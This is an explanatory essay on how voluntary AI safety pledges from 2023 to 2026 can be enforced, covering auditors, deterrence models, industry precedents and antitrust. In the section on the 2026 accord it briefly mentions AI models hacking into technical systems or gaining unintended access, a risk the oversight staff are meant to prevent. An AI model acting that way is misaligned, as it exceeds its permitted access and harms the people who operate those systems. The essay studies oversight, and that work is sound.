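# Enforcing Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

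## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and what enforcing one means

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required a company to make. In AI safety, most such promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable at the time. Since 2023, these companies have promised to attack their own models before release to find dangerous behaviour, to protect their models' learned parameters ("weights"), to publish the results of their tests and, most recently, to hire outside auditors for their safety controls.

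A safety commitment is voluntary if the company chose to make it, but the company may still have to answer for breaking it. For example, no law requires a shop to advertise its coats as waterproof, but a shop that does so and sells coats that leak may hear from a regulator or a customer's lawyer. Whether a company has to answer for a broken promise depends on the words it used, who heard them, and what law already covers statements of that kind.

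### Where the promises come from

The best-known commitments are pledges to a government. Seven companies made one to President Biden's White House in July 2023, and six made one to President Trump's in September 2026. Since no company has to sign, a pledge can include only what the signatories will accept. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* that the 2023 text might be vague because that was as far as the companies were willing to go.

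A pledge at an international summit is made to several governments at once, and it can cover companies that no single one of those governments regulates. Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates joined the large American developers in making the 2024 Seoul summit pledge.

Another kind of commitment is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI adopted one, its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, before companies were asked for one at any summit. A company writes its own framework and can change it without outside approval unless a law or agreement prevents that.

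Companies also make statements to customers or investors in sales contracts, share offering documents, and reports published with new models. These statements look the least like safety pledges but may be the easiest to enforce, because long-standing laws prohibit misleading buyers and investors.

A company's promise to a government often leads it to make another to its customers. The 2023 signatories promised the White House that they would publish a report with every significant new model, and each report is also a statement to customers. The Seoul signatories promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. A company that falls short may therefore have broken its promises to both, and the government may be in a weaker position to act than customers who read what the company published.

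### The main instruments, 2023 to 2026

Five documents come up again and again. Two of them are executive orders, which are written instructions from a president to federal agencies.

- 21 July 2023: the 2023 commitments. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden White House, and eight more companies, Nvidia and IBM among them, joined in September, as the White House announced.
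- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110. President Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government on their training, security and test results.
- 21 May 2024: the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France.
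- 2 June 2026: the June 2026 order, formally Executive Order 14409. President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.
- 29 September 2026: the 2026 accord, in full the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed up to internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

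The accord takes its name from an order issued the same day. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" in that order.

Only Executive Order 14110 set out to impose requirements on developers. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical test, the reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected them, and how the model performed when testers tried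 to provoke dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. President Biden had signed it less than fifteen months earlier.

By contrast, the June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing one. Government and industry agreed on the voluntary framework that August, but officials kept it private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Outsiders who hope to hold a company to the framework can hardly compare its conduct with terms they cannot read.

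### What the companies promised in 2023 and in Seoul

The eight promises of July 2023 fall under three headings in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

On safety, the companies promised to have people, including outside experts, "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find flaws. The testers were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias. The companies also promised to work toward sharing what they learned about dangers with one another and with governments.

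Under security, they promised to protect unreleased weights, for instance by limiting access to staff whose jobs require it, and to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses. Under trust, they made four promises that vary widely in firmness: to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-made sound and images, to publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, to prioritise research on societal risks, and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

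A short paragraph on scope determined how much these commitments covered. Where the July text mentions particular models, it applies only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore keep releasing models without those commitments applying to any of them. The September 2023 version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closed that gap by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best. It also loosened the testing commitment, so that testers had to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the company would ordinarily judge what was relevant.

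Both versions state that the companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the Seoul text, which repeats the eight promises of 2023 almost item by item as "current best practices" and adds much more. Its eight numbered paragraphs serve three outcomes. The first is that companies manage risk. Each company promises to assess its models, set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain what precautions will keep its models below them, and say in advance what it will do if a model crosses one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The second outcome is accountability inside the company,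 through assigned roles and adequate resources. The third is openness to outsiders.

That third outcome is the weakest of the three. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society, and the text doesn't provide for anyone to check that judgement. Companies must also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models, so on a literal reading a company could comply by stating that none of them do.

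The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists more organisations that signed later, up to February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20. The institute also observed that speakers at the Paris summit, where the frameworks were due, talked more about AI's benefits than its risks, and it wondered what would happen to the three outcomes.

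Opinion on these pledges split early, but hardly anyone thought a pledge could replace a law. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley complained to Tech Brew in 2023 that the companies wanted to help write the test that would grade them, and Bender said "there's no teeth here". The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quoted warm praise for the Seoul pledge, as expected of a launch announcement, but some of the warmest supporters hoped it would lead to something further. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to the developer xAI, thought it would help lay a foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected it to help the public judge individual companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed it and added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany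 it. The disagreement is over whether a pledge does anything useful while there is no law, and that depends on what enforcement requires.

### The five parts of enforcement

To enforce a promise is to make the company keep it or pay for breaking it. Five things have to be in place.

A commitment can be enforced only if it is clear what would breach it. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in France, so any company that had not published one by then had broken its promise. It is much harder to say what would breach a company's promise to "prioritize" research on societal risks, because almost any research budget would be consistent with it.

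Enforcing a commitment requires someone who can tell when it is broken. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a report on its website, but hardly anyone outside the company can check who has access to its model weights. Sometimes the party a commitment was meant to benefit is well placed to notice a breach. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, would have known without investigating whether developers had given it access to their systems. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given the institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

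To enforce a commitment, someone must be entitled to act when it is broken. A citizen usually cannot sue a company just because it broke a promise to the White House. President Trump's June 2026 order includes a clause, common in such orders, stating that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government "or any other person". But a law unrelated to the pledge can also entitle someone to act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* found no enforcement mechanism in the 2023 text, but noted that a company that publicly made the promise and then broke it could face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for deceiving the public. This was a law firm's forecast about a new pledge, and no court had ruled on the point.

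Enforcing a commitment requires a consequence for breaking it, such as a fine, a court order, a cancelled contract, an insurer's refusal to provide cover, or embarrassment. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the 2026 accord as "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms in part as "police yourselves". Moral pressure is a consequence of a kind. It works best on a company that cares what its critics think, especially when those critics can prove a breach.

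Finally, the consequence must be large enough to matter. Suppose a company would gain $50 million by skipping a promised test and releasing a model a month early. If there is a one in two chance that anybody finds out, and then a one in five chance that somebody entitled to act does so, the chance of paying a fine is one in ten. A $10 million fine then has an expected cost of $1 million, and the fine would have to exceed $500 million to outweigh the gain. If discovery and action were both certain, any fine above $50 million would be enough. Better detection can therefore make up for a smaller fine, up to a point. If either chance is zero, the expected cost is zero whatever the size of the fine. Real companies are less calculating than this, and many of their staff want to keep the promise for its own sake, but a promise kept only through their goodwill is not being enforced.

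Public enforcement is action by a government body, such as a regulator or attorney general, to make a company comply or pay. For example, a consumer protection office might fine the shop with the leaking coats. Private enforcement is pressure to comply from anyone outside government, through lawsuits, contracts, audits, insurance or whistleblowing. A hiking club that ordered fifty of the coats could enforce the same promise privately by withholding payment until the shop replaces them. The distinction depends on who brings the pressure, so a customer's lawsuit is private enforcement even though a government judge hears it.

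The 2026 accord is a good test case. Each of its six signatories is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. An external auditor is a person or firm outside the company that examines its safety controls and reports on them. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

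Asking questions about this or any other promise in a certain order saves effort, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant. The first question is what the wording requires the company to do, and by when. The second is why the company might break the promise, since a promise it has no reason to break hardly needs enforcing. The third is whether anyone outside the company can tell if it has kept the promise. Government powers are worth considering only after these three questions, beginning with what a president can order and why companies hesitate to show officials an unreleased model. Consumer protection law follows, then the statutes and agreements that can turn a published policy into a duty, then lawsuits by people who have suffered harm. Auditors, insurers and employees come last, because much of their leverage depends on what a regulator or a court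 could do with what they find.

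## Reading a pledge for what it binds a company to do

A reader can find out what a pledge requires by asking six questions about each promise in it: who must act, what exactly they must do, by when, who checks, who sees the result, and what happens if they break the promise.

Suppose a landlord writes to his tenants, "We will have the boiler inspected." The letter makes clear who must act, but little else. The inspector could be unqualified, the visit could be three years away, and the letter gives tenants no right to see the report. Now suppose the letter says, "A licensed engineer will inspect the boiler by 1 November and send every tenant the report. If that doesn't happen, we will take £50 a week off the rent until it does." On 2 November any tenant can tell whether the landlord has kept his promise, and knows what to ask for if he hasn't.

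When reading a corporate pledge, it helps to start with the verb. "Publish" and "hire" are easy to check against a date, but a company that promises to "work toward" something, as the 2023 signatories did with sharing what they learned about dangers, can cite a single meeting as evidence of good faith. Qualifying phrases matter as much. Early government access under the June 2026 order lasts for up to 30 days, with no lower limit, so one afternoon would fit the wording. Adjectives such as "independent" and "minimum" need a definition nearby, because otherwise the company can supply its own.

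### The four commitments of the 2026 accord

President Trump published the 2026 accord on the day he hosted the companies at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, has a copy. The accord's four commitments concern internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee.

Each of the six signatories has to keep these promises itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks list xAI as a signatory, while Stan lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The difference could matter for a promise about board committees, since a parent company and its subsidiary can have different boards. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord, so it does not apply to them.

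As part of their internal controls, the companies promise to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, alignment meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The quoted wording comes from Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, a report for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Duball adds that oversight staff must have enough authority to ensure that models do not hack into technical systems or gain unintended access.

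A lawyer could read that last part in two ways. It might be a promise about results, in which case a single break-in by a model would breach it. Or it might be a promise to give certain staff authority, in which case a model could break into somebody's network without the company breaching its promise, provided the staff had the power to prevent it. A company in trouble would presumably argue for the second reading. The promise to monitor is even looser, because a company could watch a dangerous capability grow with every new model, carry on as before and still be keeping its promise.

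The internal team is to run these controls. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already employ people who work on model safety, so a company might keep this promise by renaming an existing group. The team's existence would matter far less than whether it could delay a release and whom it could tell if managers overruled it.

The accord partly answers the question of whom the safety team can tell. Each board is to appoint an independent committee that oversees the team and the internal and external auditors, receives their reports and makes its own assessments, according to a one-sentence summary in Sina Finance's *白宫人工智能协议* (2026). This would let the team take bad news to directors even if the chief executive would prefer not to hear it. The committee is the most developed part of the accord's provisions on who does the checking.

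But the same clause would let a company show the auditor's report only to its directors, because the summary mentions no other readers. The committee's independence also has limits. Directors usually count as independent if they do not work for the company or have significant business with it, but shareholders elect them, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta.

Duball describes the requirements for outside assessment as broad. The text doesn't define what qualifies a person or firm to audit an AI developer or how independent of the company the auditor must be.

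### What the December dates added

The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. They came on 3 December 2026, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are to be members. The force may be the 10-person safety board that, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), President Trump was planning when the companies signed.

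The White House published the deadlines in a post on X, which Stan set out in full. The table below applies the six questions to each promise with a deadline. It omits the party that must act, which is always each signatory, and instead lists what the December wording leaves open. The entries on checking and on who sees the result follow from the board committee's role.

| What the company must do | By when | What the wording leaves open | Who checks | Who sees the result | What follows a breach |
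|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | How detailed the roadmap is and how long the timeline runs | Anyone who reads the announcement | The public | No penalty announced |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 | How high the minimum is | Board committee, with help from the team and the auditor | Board committee | No penalty announced |
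| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Size, budget and power to delay a release | Board committee | Board committee | No penalty announced |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Qualifications, independence, scope and date for finishing | Board committee | Board committee | No penalty announced |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim only | What counts as independent and how often the committee meets | Nobody named | Nobody named | No penalty announced |

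The dates do make some breaches easy to identify. A company with no external auditor on 1 January 2027 has broken its promise, however "auditor" is defined. The roadmap is probably the most useful of the five promises to outsiders, because the company has to announce it. Journalists and customers can compare the six roadmaps and ask a year later which companies kept to their own timelines. By contrast, a company has to hire an auditor but doesn't have to say whom it hired.

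The board meeting is the weakest item, because the companies only "aim" to hold it. If a company's directors have not met by 31 January, the company can say it tried to find a date, and an outsider would have trouble proving otherwise.

Another difficulty is that the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts on 31 December may have little more than a roadmap to compare the company's conduct with. The board committee may not have met by then either, so managers could end up choosing who audits their own work. For a listed company's financial accounts, American law makes the board's audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. A careful AI company could do the same without any change to the accord, though the December schedule doesn't require it. Its board committee could meet in December, choose the auditor and ask for a first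 report once the standards exist.

The standards pose a separate problem because they are "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. One company might require itself to test every model for hacking ability before any employee uses it, while another might require the test only before the public uses it. The second company's staff could then use an untested model for months, and an honest auditor could still report that both companies had fully met their standards.

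The column for the consequences of a breach is the emptiest. Duball found that the administration had announced no enforcement mechanism when the companies signed, and the December schedule added dates but no penalties. The task force might still have some influence, because its members hold senior posts in a government that buys from these companies and can investigate them. A chief executive might hesitate to tell them that the company had done nothing by a deadline. But officials would choose when to use that influence, and they could overlook a serious breach by a company they liked while objecting to a trivial one by a company they didn't.

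### Two ways to keep the auditor promise

Much of the accord depends on the auditor, but the promise to hire one rules out little. Two imaginary signatories, Alder and Birch, can illustrate this.

Alder's independent directors interview several firms and choose one that has never sold the company anything else. The contract gives the firm six months, access to test records and staff, and permission to run its own tests on an unreleased model. The firm must deliver its report by 30 June, whatever it finds. It reports that Alder skipped a required test before three of its last twenty releases, and the directors order changes.

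On 30 December, Birch's managers sign a letter hiring a consultancy for an audit. The consultancy already earns ten times the audit fee by advising Birch on other matters. Its task is to read Birch's written safety policies and confirm that they exist. It will not see any test records, and the letter sets no deadline for a report. By the following summer, the consultancy has written half a draft.

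On 31 December both companies could truthfully announce that they had hired an external auditor. Even in the summer, Birch had not broken the promise, because the promise set no deadline for finishing the audit. Birch could also keep describing itself as under external audit for as long as the consultancy kept working.

They differ partly in depth. Computer security auditors commonly distinguish between checking that a control is properly designed on a particular day and checking that it worked over several months. A rule that two employees must approve any copying of model weights might be well designed, but the logs might show that one of them approves everything on the other's behalf, which Birch's consultancy would never find out. The word "auditor" covers both kinds of work, and most readers of a press release will assume the more thorough kind.

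Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, called the gap a "giant loophole" and asked "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai, *Schellman CEO*, 2026). Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues for rules on the ground that a credible market protects careful auditors from "being undercut" by careless ones. If a thorough audit costs $2 million and a cursory one costs $100,000, and either satisfies the accord, firms that do thorough work will lose business to firms that don't, unless the client wants to know the truth. Both pieces come from people with something to sell. Schellman offers accredited AI assurance, so a rule requiring accreditation would probably bring it customers. That is a reason to be wary of their preferred remedy, but the wording of the clause itself shows the gap.

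A tighter clause could answer all six questions and still be short. It could say that each company's independent directors will appoint, by 31 December 2026, a firm that earns no other income from the company. The firm would test whether the company's safety controls worked from January to June 2027 and publish its conclusions by 30 September. The company would release no new frontier model until the firm had published them.

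There are good reasons not to write the clause that way yet. Auditing a frontier developer's safety controls is new work, and a detailed rule written in the autumn of 2026 might lock in the wrong tests or exclude the few people who understand the models. Publication might also reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use. These are good arguments for leaving the choice of tests open and letting auditors withhold some details, but they are much less persuasive as arguments for omitting a finishing date or a rule on conflicts of interest, since neither depends on how the technology develops. Other industries have long faced the question of whether auditors paid by the company can be independent in practice, and the evidence from them is relevant to any stricter version of the promise.

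### The argument over "morally binding"

President Trump did not present the accord as law. Duball reports that he called it "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen among developers. Scripps News used the idea in its headline, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump gave a practical reason, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex.

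He is right that much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. But the accord's promise to hire an auditor makes sense only if an outsider can usefully examine a company's controls. If outsiders can do that, complexity is a poor reason for leaving their qualifications and deadlines undefined.

President Trump also said that when people use the models for harm, "we are going to nab them", and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The omission may mean nothing, since Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the commission in January 2025, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the meeting that produced the December dates.

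Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies "free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight", in the words of the Brookings Institution's summary. The table mostly supports this objection. A signatory decides how high its minimum standards are, what its team may do and how much its auditor examines. However, the accord does require it to have a team and an auditor, and since December it has not been able to put off either indefinitely. These requirements constrain a company somewhat, though it could meet them easily.

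Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, thinks self-regulation has failed. Her objection goes further than Wheeler's. Better drafting, such as defining the scope of an audit, could answer much of what Wheeler says, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks companies will not police themselves under any wording. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center holds a similar view. According to Duball, he told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks was "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. Whether he and Khan are right depends more on what a company stands to gain by breaking the accord than on how the accord is worded.

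Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, judges the accord more favourably. It is "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, according to the summary of *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), although other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The lack of progress in Congress lends this view some support. Duball describes federal lawmakers as at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that developments in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI. The six companies agreed on four commitments while Congress had agreed on none, and even a weak promise with a date on it may be better than waiting for a bill that never passes. The outcome would be worse if legislators took the accord as a reason to stop trying to pass a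 law.

The signatories have not presented the accord as final. Zuckerberg told reporters "this is a start", and according to the text, codification (writing its terms into law) may come later. The word "may" commits nobody to anything, and Duball reports that President Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. If Congress did take up the accord, it would have to do more than copy it. A statute that only required each developer to "hire an external auditor" could punish a company that hired no one, but Birch would fully comply with it.

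## Why a company might break a promise it meant to keep

A company can sign a safety pledge sincerely in September and have strong commercial reasons to break it by March. Suppose its managers promise to finish a full set of tests before every release, and expect this to take a few days. Then a rival brings out a better model, customers start to leave, and the testers ask for two more weeks. Nobody at the company has changed their mind about safety, but keeping the promise would now cost far more in lost sales than the managers expected when they made it.

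Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. Two simple models help show when this pressure is strong enough to make a company break a promise. In the first, a single company weighs a breach against the likely penalty. In the second, rivals each keep a promise only while the others do.

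### When a breach pays

A company gains from breaking a promise when

G > p(S + R)

Here G is what the company gains from the breach, p is the chance that somebody detects it, S is the legal sanction (a fine or damages, for example), and R is the loss of reputation, measured in money. R includes the cost of losing customers and skilled staff.

For example, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $1.92 billion a fortnight. If finishing a promised test would delay a release by two weeks and cost the company 5% of that fortnight's revenue, G is about $96 million. If p is 0.5, S is $1 million and reputation doesn't matter, the company would expect to pay $500,000 for a breach worth $96 million. To deter the company, S and R must total at least $192 million, so R must be at least $191 million.

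That is less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. A few large customers could take that much business to a rival after a scandal, so reputation can deter a company that would hardly notice the fine. But this works only if customers find out and care. If the chance of detection were one in twenty, R would have to be about $1.9 billion. Many users would never hear about a skipped test, and some would be glad to have the new model two weeks early.

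The same arithmetic shows how a sincere promise can fail. If a rival's launch triples the cost of the delay, R has to exceed $570 million, even though the fine and the chance of detection haven't changed since the company signed.

The formula leaves out staff who would keep the promise for its own sake. It also uses one value of p for both penalties, even though a newspaper might expose a breach that no regulator pursues. It is better for comparing remedies than for predicting what a particular company will do.

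A company would save little by breaking the 2026 accord's promise to hire an external auditor, since even a thorough audit costs far less than a delayed release. Keeping its commitments becomes expensive later, if the auditor finds a skipped test days before a release and running it would mean a delay. The auditor helps mainly by raising p. In the example, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the total penalty needed from $960 million to $192 million. But if the auditor tells only the board committee, customers won't know about the breach, and the directors would have to impose any penalty themselves.

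### When rivals watch one another

What a company stands to gain also depends on its rivals. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites an argument by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others that racing on safety is a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off cooperating but each believes it would do better by defecting. The two-player version is called the prisoner's dilemma.

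Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two imaginary signatories, decide every quarter whether to run their promised tests. R now means the reward for cooperating, not a loss of reputation. If both companies run the tests, each gets R = 3. If both skip them, each gets P = 1. If only one skips them, it gets T = 5, the temptation payoff, and the other gets 0. In a single quarter, each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip them, and each gets 1 when it could have had 3.

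Repeating the game can change the outcome. Suppose Alder keeps testing until it sees that Birch has skipped a test, then stops testing for good. Birch has to weigh the short-term gains from skipping tests against a lower payoff in every later quarter. Let δ be the weight Birch puts on the next quarter, so if δ = 0.8, a payoff next quarter is worth 80% as much as the same payoff now. Let k be the number of quarters before Alder sees the breach.

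If Birch keeps its promise, it gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it breaks the promise, it gets T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If Alder sees a breach after one period, cooperation holds as long as δ is at least 0.50. A company has to be more patient to resist a breach that stays hidden longer, so the threshold rises to about 0.71 if Alder takes two periods to see it and about 0.79 if Alder takes three.

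An auditor who reported once a year could leave a breach hidden for four quarters, which puts the threshold at about 0.84. The accord sets no date by which its auditors must finish, so k has no upper limit.

AI developers may also have a low δ, because some think the race could end soon. Suppose Birch sees a 30% chance each quarter that one company will pull so far ahead that later quarters hardly matter. Its δ is then at most 0.7. It would keep its promise if Alder could spot a breach within one quarter, but not if Alder needed two.

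Anthropic has described its own position in similar terms. Felstead quotes an essay in which the company's research institute says it expects that Anthropic would slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did so too. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks to human survival, asked every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Some labs may have thought the pause was a bad idea, so their failure to pause is only weak evidence for the model.

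In this model, Alder punishes Birch by skipping its own safety tests, which puts the public at more risk. A penalty that fell on Birch alone would be better. Other industries have tried to organise such penalties, with mixed results.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

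In October 1989 the chemical industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress in an annual report, which the chief executive signed and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when two business school researchers studied the programme.

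In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox asked whether members of the Responsible Care program cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used reports that factories had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

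Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members of the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on the researchers' scale of relative emissions, or roughly a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement. In a separate comparison of total emissions before and after the launch, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two.

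This is better evidence that membership didn't help than that it did harm. When King and Lenox used a method that controls for fixed differences between firms, the gap in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox later credited this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

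King and Lenox think some companies used membership as a "smoke screen", since a careless member and a careful one could display the same badge. The deterrence formula suggests this would work because detection was unlikely and, since the public blamed the whole industry for an accident, much of the loss of reputation fell on other companies. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) makes the more general point that failing to self-regulate often harms the industry but may not harm the individual firm. If the public blamed "AI" for a disaster, a developer that had skipped its tests would likewise share the reputational damage with rivals that had run theirs.

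The usual example of success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American reactor operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox cite the work of Joseph Rees, who judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He noted that it involved fewer companies than Responsible Care and that government regulation had reduced competition between them. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs was therefore in less danger of losing its customers to a rival, which kept G low. (Operators also insured one another, so each had money at stake in the others' plants.)

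INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

The evidence for INPO differs in kind from the evidence on Responsible Care. Almost every American reactor operator belonged to INPO, so there were almost no non-members to compare them with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO may deserve only part of the credit.

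Like INPO, the 2026 accord has few members, but they compete fiercely, and the accord names no regulator that could stop a release. Each company also chooses its own auditor, whereas INPO assesses all its members. In these respects the accord is closer to Responsible Care, although it calls for an auditor from the start, while the chemical industry adopted outside checks later. By 2002 the industry could tell critics that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

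### Why AI companies cannot freely punish one another

The six signatories might try to create their own penalties. They could agree not to release a model until an auditor had approved its tests, and to stop doing business with any company that broke the agreement. American antitrust law makes this risky. King and Lenox cited the same law as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members.

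Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a formal agreement to pause AI development could fall into that category. The features that would make it effective, such as verification and consequences for defecting, would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

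Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient towards closely monitored pauses, since AI's risks fall largely on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers would have to consider that finding out could take years of litigation and end in triple damages.

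Such a case began on 18 September 2026, when four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their models, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no internal documents.

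In one of those statements, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as reported in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The subscribers cite the request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent.

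The suit's claims are only allegations, but they give companies a reason to be careful about saying "we will if they will" in public. Cooperation in the repeated game depends on companies being able to say this and be believed.

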